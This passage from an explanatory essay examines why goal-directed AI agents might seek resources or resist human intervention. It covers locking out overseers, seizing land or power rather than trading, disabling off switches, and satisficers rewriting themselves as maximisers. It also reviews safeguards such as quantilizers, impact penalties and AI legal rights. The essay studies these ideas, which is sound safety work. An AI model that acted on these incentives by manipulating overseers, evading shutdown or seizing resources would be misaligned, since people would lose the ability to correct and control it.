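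This protection covers the people who do the work, but not necessarily those who control the switch. If a dozen engineers control the reservoir's valves, the agent could lock them out and keep its farm workers. Clark makes the same point about agents with kind goals. An agent that wants people to flourish can't achieve that by killing them, but it could still gain by manipulating its overseers. Clark puts the staff of the leading AI laboratories and their regulators at roughly 20,000, out of 8.1 billion people. A goal that adds up everyone's welfare would therefore give very little weight to harm done to the overseers. Clark accepts that the argument fails if the agent's goal forbids it from ever violating the overseers' freedom to decide.

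Firms and employees face much the same calculation, since owners, managers and governments can overrule them. They lobby regulators, keep information to themselves and try to become too important to replace, but they almost never try to eliminate whoever can overrule them. Clark takes this as evidence that the quieter responses are the ones to worry about, which seems right, at least while an agent still depends on people.

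All of this rests on the strong assumption that an intervention can only hinder the agent's goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in a model called the off-switch game that an agent unsure of its goal can benefit from leaving people able to switch it off, because it can learn something from their decision about what it should be doing. A wheat maximiser is sure of its goal, but it can still misread a soil sensor and flood a field. If the townspeople would notice and close the valve, their power to intervene could increase the harvest.

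Clark concedes both points and limits the argument to agents that see no value in being corrected, either about their goals or about their own mistakes. For those agents, the argument still applies to almost any goal. Clark suspects that training normally produces such agents, but admits that the present evidence counts against this.

Clark also checked whether AI models would reach the same conclusion from the premises alone. Eight models, each from a different company, read a description, without Clark's argument, of an agent with a fixed goal and a task that takes time. People could override the agent, and it saw no corrective value in being overridden. In a first trial with one answer from each model, all eight concluded that a possible override lowers what the agent can expect to achieve. The description had called the override outside the agent's control, so only five concluded that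 the agent has a reason to make an override less likely.

Clark then reworded that premise and collected 79 answers. Of these, 76 recognised that intervention would harm the agent's goal, and 60 said without hedging that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less harmful to that goal. Six of the eight models made the whole argument in most of their answers. A single AI model scored the answers. The results are decent evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise was the assumption about correction, and the models were reasoning about an imaginary agent rather than choosing what to do themselves.

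As Clark acknowledges, the argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Hardware failures, competing agents and shortages all reduce what an agent can expect to achieve, and any of them might matter more than human intervention. If the agent behaves well, people have little reason to override it. On the farm, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the reservoir would mean an expected loss of 0.04 units of wheat. The agent would still have a reason to reduce that chance, but hardly a strong enough one to justify a lock on the gate.

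## When does taking control pay better than trading?

The wheat-growing agent supplied a town with water because the townspeople's work added to the harvest. Some critics of the argument think most powerful agents would have a similar reason to cooperate, since cooperation is also useful for almost any goal. In *Beyond AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically because doing so would let them gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares quote his conclusion: "In a surprisingly strong sense, ethics and science are the same thing." Mark Waser, who called ethics an attractor for intelligent behaviour, made much the same argument.

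In 2015, the physicist Frank Tipler gave a different reason for optimism, arguing that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. If so, people wouldn't need to be useful to anyone, as long as they owned nothing worth the trouble of taking.

### Abundance elsewhere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that an agent can collect energy both in the asteroid belt and on Earth. It would leave people's land alone only if taking it used up more than it yielded. They find that implausible because the Earth's surface is so rich in energy. By their figures, sunlight brings roughly 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold roughly 100 million joules.

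Burning every living thing would yield only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so an agent seeking energy would gain more from the land. If growing one person's food takes 2,000 square metres, solar panels that captured a fifth of the sunlight there would supply about 46 kilowatts on average, enough to run 46 one-kilowatt processors. As farmland, the same area supplies about 10 million joules of food a day, which would run one of those processors for less than three hours.

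Tipler's point still affects what an agent would take first. It would probably cover deserts with panels before farmland, because fewer people would resist. If it could collect sunlight in space, it might never take farmland at all. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent that already used the rest would gain almost nothing from the Earth's share, and even a small risk or expense could deter it. But this only helps people who are still alive when the agent gets into space, because until then it has only the Earth to draw on.

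### What an hour of human work is worth

Hall and Waser's objection depends on how much an agent gains by trading with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade, but only while trade yields more than force. They call Waser's view reasonable for a machine that is not much more powerful than all of humanity. A much stronger machine might gain far more by covering the land with robotic laboratories than by trading, and if so, it would build them even if people could no longer live there.

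Trade can be worthwhile even for an agent that is better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because she earns $500 in the half hour she saves. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns, meaning that she gives up less by preparing one than the lawyer does.

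Suppose an AI agent wants as many computer chips as possible but also has to feed the workers at its power station. In an hour, the agent can make 100 chips or 50 units of food, and a person can make 1 chip or 2 units of food.

The agent gives up 2 chips for every unit of food it grows, while the person gives up only half a chip. If the person spends an hour growing 2 units of food for the agent, the agent saves the time it would have needed to make 4 chips. The person could have made 1 chip in that hour, so they won't accept less than 1 chip in return. The agent therefore gains at most

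4 − 1 = 3 chips per hour of human work

The agent gains that much only if it keeps the whole benefit of the trade. If the two sides split the benefit equally, the person gets 2.5 chips for the food and the agent gains 1.5.

Now suppose the person works 40 hours a week. The agent gains at most 120 chips a week from the trade. But the person occupies land and uses energy all week, including when they are asleep. Write L for the chips that the agent could make each week with that land and energy, K for what it would give up each week to seize and hold them, and G for its weekly gain from trade. The agent does better by seizing them if

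L − K > G

If the land and energy would yield 150 chips a week and nobody resisted, the agent would gain 30 chips a week by taking them. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but that gain can be smaller than the value of what the other side owns.

Demanding a larger share of the benefit from trade makes the person less safe. If they insist on half, the agent gains only 60 chips a week by trading, so it has a reason to seize land that would yield 70.

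### When the agent improves

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can become more valuable as an AI becomes more capable, because each hour it spends on a minor task is an hour it can't spend on more productive work. The table shows when this is true if the person's abilities stay the same.

| Agent's chips per hour | Agent's food per hour | Chips it gives up per unit of food | Its largest gain per hour of human work |
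|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| 200 | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 39 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the agent gets better only at making chips, human farmers become much more valuable to it. If it gets twice as good at everything, its gain from trade doesn't change, although it can probably make more from the person's land. If it gets better only at growing food, the gain can disappear. So greater ability protects people only when the agent improves at making what it wants most but not at the work people do for it, which seems risky to rely on.

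Measuring the agent's output by the hour is also a problem because a program, unlike a lawyer with limited hours, can run more copies of itself. It is more likely to be short of processors or electricity. Salib and Goldstein discuss an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of processors, it may gain by paying people to look after its servers, since that frees processors to search for primes. It can pay them with something it has plenty of, perhaps electricity or a vaccine formula.

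If the AI is short of electricity, hiring people makes the shortage worse, because they need energy to stay alive and, by assumption, the AI could do their work with less. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope a very capable AI would end the shortage by helping to build fusion reactors, after which processors would be the scarce resource again. But processors run on electricity, so an AI that kept building them could run short of power a second time.

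### What makes seizure expensive

People can protect themselves by making their land worth less to an agent that seizes it. In the chip example, the agent gains 30 chips a week by taking land that yields 150. If seizing the land takes a one-time effort worth 6,000 chips, the agent recovers that in 200 weeks, so a patient agent will still seize it. If the agent has to give up 40 chips a week for as long as it holds the land, it loses 10 chips a week overall. A lasting threat, such as sabotage or repeated court fines, therefore deters a patient agent better than a single large battle.

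Salib and Goldstein suppose that a war between people and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and that each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better under any agreement that gives each more than 40 per cent.

The same calculation looks much worse for people if the AI is stronger. Say it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, and war would destroy only 2 per cent. The AI can expect

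0.95 × 98 = 93.1 per cent

An agreement would still be better for both sides than war, but it could leave people with at most 6.9 per cent of the resources. The expected losses from war can deter both sides from fighting without giving people a decent share, much as the townspeople's work earned them a ration of water regardless of how much they needed.

A weaker side can try to make victory less attractive. Armies have often burned crops as they retreated so that the enemy couldn't eat them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. They also point out that an off switch doesn't have to work every time to deter an attack. Both ideas assume that the AI can't find and disable the system or switch first.

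Rivals of similar strength may be a better safeguard. Bostrom acknowledges that they complicate an agent's reasons for gathering resources, and he thinks this is true even if the agent merely can't rule out that an equal exists. In a footnote he adds that a superintelligent machine might suspect it was living in a computer simulation run by another one, and might act differently as a result. That offers little hope, but it shows that suspicion alone might be enough to make an agent cautious.

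Rivals don't necessarily protect third parties, though. European governments competed for territory in the 1880s but still agreed on rules for dividing up Africa. Rival AI agents might likewise lose less by sharing out people's land than by fighting over it. People would be safer if one of the agents depended on them for something and was willing to defend them.

Bostrom describes how an agent might keep cooperating after cooperation stopped benefiting it. An agent may miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its word. It could therefore make keeping its earlier promises one of its final goals, and let its partners check that it had done so. It would then honour a bargain even after it became strong enough to break it. This would protect people only if they could reliably inspect an AI's goals, and had insisted on doing so while the AI still needed them.

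### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose keeping trade attractive to AI systems by giving them the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have these rights. Under present law, an AI couldn't keep what it earned by working for people, and its owner could delete it at any time, so it would have little reason to cooperate.

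In a simple game, people and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. If both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

People could try to prevent this by promising never to switch the AI off. Salib and Goldstein treat such a promise as a gift from people to the AI, and show that it works only for some payoffs. If people could get 5,000 from a one-sided attack, they could give the AI 1,500 of that and keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they get if both sides leave each other alone. The AI would then do better by accepting than by fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, any gift large enough for the AI to accept would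 leave people with less than 3,000. The AI might also suspect that people would break the promise later.

Trade can pay better than attacking if it goes on for long enough, because both sides gain from each exchange. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange is worth 3 to each side and that the two sides can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Courts can enforce these small contracts one at a time, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to start a war, because the winner might destroy the courts.

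This is a clever argument, but the numbers are doing a lot of work. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total can never exceed

3 / 0.001 = 3,000

so even an endless series of exchanges is worth less than an attack. The discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per exchange for trade to win. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. If after each exchange there is a one in a thousand chance that the AI no longer needs human work, it can expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000.

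The game also gives the winner of an attack a single payoff, while trade gives repeated payoffs. But land keeps producing after someone steals it, so the comparison is fair only if the 5,000 includes everything the winner will ever make from what it takes.

Even when the game includes trade, both sides can end up fighting. Each does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade goes with peace among humans. For example, Indian cities with a long history of Hindu-Muslim trade have less religious violence today, and a survey of research on trade and conflict between countries found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. This is encouraging, but in none of these cases could one side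 do all of the other's work with fewer resources.

The most obvious objection to the proposal is that money and property would make an AI more powerful. It could trade peacefully for years, buy computers and influence, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but reply that without rights, an AI dangerous enough for them to matter would already have attacked, so at worst rights delay the conflict. The delay could still make things worse, because people might have defeated the AI while it was weaker and learned from the experience.

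Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to AI systems' rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, or from buying weapons and political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computers. An AI with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, because a large population of cooperating copies might have little reason to trade with people.

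Salib and Goldstein admit that none of this would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. They say that granting or withholding rights makes no difference for such an AI. The proposal is most useful in a middle period, when an AI is strong enough to be a threat but still needs people or has reason to fear them. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and it could be short.

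### How Alcoa kept electricity from its rivals

Companies are the nearest thing to profit maximisers that anyone has observed for long, and they usually pay for their resources. They can also pay to keep a resource away from others, as the American aluminium company Alcoa did.

Extracting aluminium from its ore takes a lot of electricity. *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Hand, 1945), the judgment in the government's appeal against Alcoa, describes how the company bought power under contracts from at least 1895. At least three of these contracts barred the power company from supplying anyone else who wanted to make aluminium. Alcoa also made agreements with foreign producers to limit imports into the United States.

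The covenants still let the power companies supply a paper mill or a town. If Alcoa had worried only about running short of electricity, it would have had as much reason to object to those customers, so the wording suggests it was worried about competition.

The government sued in 1912, and a court banned several of the restrictions with Alcoa's consent. At the time, Alcoa failed to mention some of its other covenants with power companies. It later said it had forgotten them, and the trial judge in the next case believed it.

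### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory behind this kind of exclusion in 1983. A company can profit by making its competitors less efficient, even if it becomes no more efficient itself. Suppose two companies can each make aluminium for $80 a tonne, and competition keeps the price at $80. The first pays a power company not to supply the second, which then has to buy more expensive electricity, and its costs rise to $95 a tonne.

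The first company can now charge just under $95. If it sells 1,000 tonnes, it earns almost $15,000 more than before. Suppose the power company loses $5,000 in profit by refusing the second customer. If the first company pays it between $5,000 and $15,000, both are better off. The second company can't easily match the offer, because it was making no profit at a price of $80. Aluminium buyers fund the whole arrangement through the higher price.

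In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) turned the theory into a two-step test for courts. A court should first ask whether the company's conduct unavoidably and significantly raises its competitors' costs. If so, the court should ask whether this lets the company raise its own price above the competitive level. They expected few claims of exclusion to pass both steps.

*Exclusion and Antitrust*, a shorter article by the same pair, uses Alcoa as a classic example of paying for exclusion alone. In their account, Alcoa allegedly paid power companies to withhold electricity from its rivals and bought none from them itself, so it was paying only for the ability to raise prices. They date the contracts to 1914. Hand describes covenants from the 1890s onwards, in contracts under which Alcoa did buy electricity. The two accounts may concern different contracts, but the covenants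 Hand describes are a less pure example.

The covenants also probably did little. Lopatka and Godek (1992) reject the popular reading of the case in *Another Look at ALCOA: Raising Rivals' Costs Does Not Improve the View*. The dates in Hand's judgment give them some support. Until 1909, patents kept everyone else in the United States from competing with Alcoa, so the covenants had no domestic rivals to hold back. A court banned several of the restrictions in 1912, so the period when they could have mattered most lasted about three years. Alcoa then remained the only American producer of new aluminium for another 28 years. If a lack of electricity had been the main obstacle, somebody should have entered the industry once it was gone.

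That evidence isn't conclusive, because the ban didn't cover some covenants and a competitor discouraged in 1910 might not have tried again. Hand thought that Alcoa's unlawful practices had partly preserved its monopoly between 1909 and 1912. But the agreements with foreign producers may have done more to preserve it than those with power companies. Alcoa's share of the new aluminium on sale in the country fell from nearly 91 per cent in 1912 to about 72 per cent in 1913, after the court banned several restrictions of both kinds. One year's figures aren't conclusive either, especially since the share later rose above 90 per cent again.

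So the Alcoa case is decent evidence that a profit-seeking company will try to deny a resource to its rivals, but weak evidence that the attempt works. The attempt matters more to the argument about maximisers, because it shows that an agent can have a reason to restrict what others use even where the restriction turns out to achieve very little.

### Exclusion by contract and by price

Alcoa used ordinary contracts to stop power companies from supplying other aluminium makers. Trade can therefore be a way of taking control, rather than a peaceful alternative to it. An AI system with the right to make contracts could offer a power company the same kind of deal, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems that right would need competition law as well as contract law.

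An agent can also trade with people on terms that leave them very little. *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950), a later opinion in the same litigation, records that the appeal court had found Alcoa guilty of an unlawful price squeeze in aluminium sheet. In a price squeeze, a company charges its competitors so much for a raw material, and sells its own finished product for so little, that they can't earn enough to stay in business. Alcoa's competitors could still buy the metal, but Alcoa had considerable control over whether they could profit from it.

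An agent can sometimes keep a resource from others without a special contract, by paying more for it. AlCircle's *Rising power costs put new smelters at risk, believes Alcoa* reports a warning from Beerman, speaking for Alcoa, that new aluminium smelters will find it hard to compete for electricity with data centres, which are willing to pay far more. Alcoa tried to keep electricity from other smelters over a century ago, and data centres may now do so unintentionally.

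If an AI agent could make more from a kilowatt-hour than a household could afford to pay for it, the agent could legally outbid the household for electricity. People who owned power stations or land would get rich, but those with only their work to sell would be in trouble if the agent no longer needed it. Property rights wouldn't prevent this, because they protect what people already own and don't guarantee a supply of what they have to buy.

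### How companies differ from maximisers

Companies are a poor model of a maximiser. The people in them can refuse to carry out a plan because they think it is wrong or because they fear prison. Companies also face governments much stronger than themselves. Alcoa, for example, accepted a court order in 1912, and it had no realistic way of defeating the United States. These differences suggest that companies behave better than an unrestrained maximiser would. Language models running simulated businesses are a closer comparison in one respect, since they have no staff who might object.

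Alcoa wanted money, so it needed customers who could afford aluminium. Raising a rival's costs helped Alcoa only because those customers would then pay a higher price. An agent that wanted to own as much aluminium as possible would gain nothing from a higher price unless it had some to sell. It would have less reason than Alcoa to hold back a competitor that used other sources of electricity and ore, but it would also have no reason to keep customers.

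## Does a capped or many-part goal remove the incentive?

Capping an agent's goal or giving it several goals can help, but neither reliably removes the reason to acquire resources. A cap is meant to make premise 2 false, so that more resources wouldn't get the agent any more of what it wants. An agent that wanted exactly 100 tonnes of aluminium, for example, would seem to have no use for the 101st. Giving the agent several goals targets premise 4, so that seizing a town's water would help with one goal and hurt another.

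### Thirty-two paperclips

Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if there are at least 32 paperclips that meet its specification, and 0 otherwise. After making 32, it assigns a probability of only 0.999 to all of them passing, because no measuring instrument is perfect. That is also its expected utility. Another check, with repairs if necessary, would raise both to 0.9999, so the machine can still gain 0.0009 from the check even though a 33rd paperclip would be useful only as a spare.

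Bostrom therefore expects such a machine to keep testing as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the machine, any gain is enough reason to continue.

A small penalty for using resources changes the answer. Suppose each check uses one unit of resources and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, and the designers subtract 0.00005 from the machine's utility for every unit it uses.

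| Check | Probability afterwards | Gain with no charge | Gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.00085 |
| 2nd | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| 3rd | 0.999999 | 0.000009 | −0.000041 |

The penalty makes the machine stop after two checks, when it would otherwise never stop. This is encouraging, since the penalty is only a twenty-thousandth of what the whole task is worth. But like the chess robot's penalty for stealing computers, it leaves the machine a reason to get resources in any way the penalty doesn't cover.

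A cap also makes an agent cautious. Once the machine is 99.9 per cent sure of success, no plan can add more than 0.001 to its expected utility. If seizing a factory carried a 1 per cent chance that somebody would melt down the paperclips in response, the expected loss would be about ten times the largest possible gain. But a cap doesn't remove the incentive to stop people who could interfere. If a scrap dealer already had a one in five chance of getting hold of the paperclips, the machine would have a strong reason to stop the dealer.

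*Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends a gentler version of the same idea, in which AI companies train their systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. If such a system's utility is the square root of its money, for instance, it would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5.

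The same caution could make an AI prefer a deal to a takeover. Suppose a takeover attempt has an even chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would cooperate only if offered more than half of everything, while the square-root AI would accept anything over a quarter. If the chance of winning were 95 per cent, the square-root AI would want about 90 per cent. At the same odds, an AI with no use for more than 1 per cent of all resources would settle for 0.95 per cent. A hard cap therefore protects people much better than gradually diminishing returns do against an AI that would probably win.

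### Accepting what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected result passes a set threshold. A satisficer that needed a 99 per cent chance of having 32 good paperclips would stop at 99.9 per cent, even if further checks used no time or resources.

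A very drastic plan can also pass the threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer whose goal is an expected nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. It could reach the same threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser, since a maximiser would make at least as many paperclips on average as a satisficer in its place. For a machine that can edit its own code, this might be easier than working out how to make paperclips. A commenter on the essay adds that the satisficer might instead build a "maximising resource-gathering minion", which could carry on after the satisficer had met its goal.

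Another commenter invented a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so before the toss Sally can expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and could expect exactly nine. So Sally has a reason to become a maximiser before the coin lands.

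Armstrong concludes that without very well-designed rules against such tricks, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. That seems too strong. Sally's case is contrived, and ordinarily building a maximiser would meet the threshold, but the satisficer would have no reason to prefer that to buying ten paperclips from a shop. Its choice depends on how it searches through acceptable plans, which the definition doesn't specify. If it took the first acceptable plan it found, the result might be harmless or terrible, depending on where it looked first.

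Some commenters would cap the value of each outcome before calculating the expected value. Sally would then value nine and ten paperclips equally, so she would have no reason to change. She would also refuse a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer could accept. But as Armstrong replies, such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. It therefore has the same reason as Bostrom's machine to keep checking.

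### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes an agent called a *quantilizer*. The agent starts with a probability distribution over ordinary plans, perhaps weighted by how likely a person would be to choose each one. It sorts the plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random using the original weights.

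If one in every million plans a human farm manager might adopt involves seizing the town's reservoir, and that plan yields the most wheat, a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the best 10,000 plans in every million, so it seizes the reservoir with probability one in 10,000.

The general bound follows from the same arithmetic. Dropping the other plans can multiply the probability of a remaining plan by at most 1/q. If no plan has a negative amount of harm, the expected harm can grow by at most the same factor:

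expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is on average at most ten times as harmful as ordinary behaviour, and one with q = 0.01 is at most 100 times as harmful. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better while keeping expected harm within this kind of limit.

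However, the bound offers little protection if the ordinary behaviour is itself risky. If one in 100 human managers would seize the reservoir, and doing so yields the most wheat, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 seizes it every time. MIRI accepts that the method depends heavily on how designers specify the ordinary plans, and that it behaves badly when the agent makes repeated choices. Suppose seizing the reservoir takes three unusual steps, and a manager would take each with a probability of one in 1,000. The manager would take all three once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that chose each step separately with q = 0.01 could take each with a probability of one in ten, and all three once in 1,000 attempts. It would then seize the reservoir a million times as often as the manager, instead of at most 100 times as often.

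A quantilizer addresses Armstrong's objection. If ordinary people rarely build powerful maximisers, it will rarely build one either, even though the maximiser would score well. But according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, nobody yet knows how to train a quantilizer.

Developers commonly use a penalty to limit optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a learned model of people's ratings. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved, on average, from its behaviour before this training. Because the measure is an average, it can stay small even if the model occasionally behaves very differently. Suppose the original model would choose a certain plan once in a million attempts, and the trained model chooses it once in 100 but otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence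 would be only about 0.08. If the ratings model mistakenly gave that plan 1,000 points, the average score would rise by about 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty fails to solve this problem when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough to ignore.

### Penalising a change in ability

A designer could also penalise the agent directly for gaining power. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The agent has a main task and a list of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing.

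Write R(s, a) for the main reward from taking action a in state s, Qᵢ(s, a) for the total discounted reward the agent could then collect if it pursued auxiliary goal i, and ∅ for doing nothing. The agent's new reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose an agent could get 10, 20 and 10 on its three auxiliary goals by doing nothing, or 16, 30 and 14 by seizing a reservoir. The changes add up to 20, which is half of the original total of 40. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 times one half, or about 0.33, so the agent seizes the reservoir only if doing so adds more than that to its main reward.

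The formula penalises gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from escaping shutdown. An agent that escapes can do much better on nearly every goal than one about to be switched off, so a formula that penalised only losses would not penalise the escape.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An agent could, for example, push a crate irreversibly into a corner on its way to a goal, or disable its off switch. It received a reward of 1 for finishing the task. The experimenters also kept a performance score, hidden from the agent, and subtracted 2 from it for a side effect. Nobody told the agent what counted as a side effect, and its auxiliary goals were random. Surprisingly, five of these goals were enough for the method to work, probably because most goals depend on the same few things, such as being able to move the crate. Instrumental convergence rests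 on the same idea, which the method uses as a safeguard.

When λ was too small, side effects came back in the crate test. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and removed any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals.

The simplest version also failed the off-switch test. It looked only one step ahead, and an agent that did nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it immediately seemed to make hardly any difference. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, and one auxiliary goal that rewards staying on, the penalty before scaling is 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. They proposed having the agent simulate several more steps of inaction before comparing.

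Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With just one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. But Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says the work doesn't provide a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. One gap is that the formula measures the agent's own abilities, so an agent that built a separate machine to seize the reservoir might receive only a small penalty if the machine's gains didn't count towards those abilities.

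### Adding other values with weights

Attainable utility preservation adds a second concern to the agent's goal and gives it a weight, λ. Designers could do the same with anything else they care about, including the town's water supply. Take a version of the farm where machines do all the work, so that each unit of water on the fields yields one unit of wheat. The agent now also values the town's water, with weight w, and tries to maximise

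(100 − t) + w × t

where t is the town's ration. If w is 0.5, you might expect the town to get about a third of the water. It gets none, because every unit is worth 1 on the fields and only 0.5 in the town. If w is 1.1, the town gets all of it and the farm grows nothing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, explain that adding up goals in this way often leads to such extremes, which economists call corner solutions. It makes sense only if wheat and drinking water are perfect substitutes.

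A designer could cap the town's part of the goal at the 40 units it needs and set its weight, w, to 2. The agent then sends the town exactly 40 units. But if it later develops a crop that yields three units of wheat per unit of water, water adds more to its goal in the fields than in the town, so the town gets nothing. The weight is safe only if it exceeds the value per unit of water of every other use the agent will ever find.

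Falling returns on both sides work better. If the agent maximises ln(wheat) + w × ln(t), the best ration is

t = 100w / (1 + w)

The town gets about 33 units when w is 0.5. A better crop doesn't change that, because tripling the harvest adds the same amount to ln(wheat) at every ration. When w is 0.05, the town gets fewer than five units, however many it needs. The agent still has a reason to acquire a second reservoir, since more water would help both parts of its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a theorem about agents that care only a little about a region.

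### Mistaking means for ends

Designers rarely write down weights for everything people value, so they often have an AI system learn a reward from people's choices. This can accidentally turn an instrumental goal into a final one. A farmer who chooses a full reservoir in April probably wants the water to grow wheat for August. If an AI learns that a full reservoir is good in itself, it has a reason to keep the reservoir full and leave the crops unwatered. Capping the amount of wheat it aims for wouldn't remove that reason.

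Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how bad the effects of even slightly confusing means with ends can be. In their three-state example, an agent in a waiting state earns nothing and has only a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it enters a preparatory state, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can move to a goal state, which gives a large reward, and then it returns to the waiting state.

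Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 per cent at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives the preparatory state 1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent get there. By that measure, an agent that stays in the preparatory state forever earns 1 per step, while one that keeps going to the goal earns about 0.21 (21 in 102 steps). So the agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

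Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as a mixture of a state's true reward and its *value*, which includes the reward people expect to follow from it. They prove that any share of value, however small, leads the agent to the worst result if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 6 per cent is enough. They also show that a common reward-learning algorithm can, given unlimited data, learn only the value. This happens when people compare single steps with the future in mind, but the algorithm treats their comparisons as judgements of immediate reward alone.

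The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often revisit the rewarding states but can easily repeat a step towards them. Something like this happened in earlier experiments with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI that people want to shut down. If it earns reward for steps towards shutting down, it may have a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

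### Language models with more than one target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models stick to capped and balanced goals when the instructions state those goals clearly. They gave four simple 100-step tasks to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models now well out of date. After every step, the model saw the current amounts and a reward that correctly reflected the goal and was lower when the model overshot a target.

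With a single target, both models mostly kept the quantity close to the right level despite random changes. With two independent targets of 100 each, they often failed to do this. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities properly for about 40 steps and then began consuming more and more of the second, which finished 227 above its target. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at a time until it was consuming 325 in a single step, and it ended 10,978 above the target.

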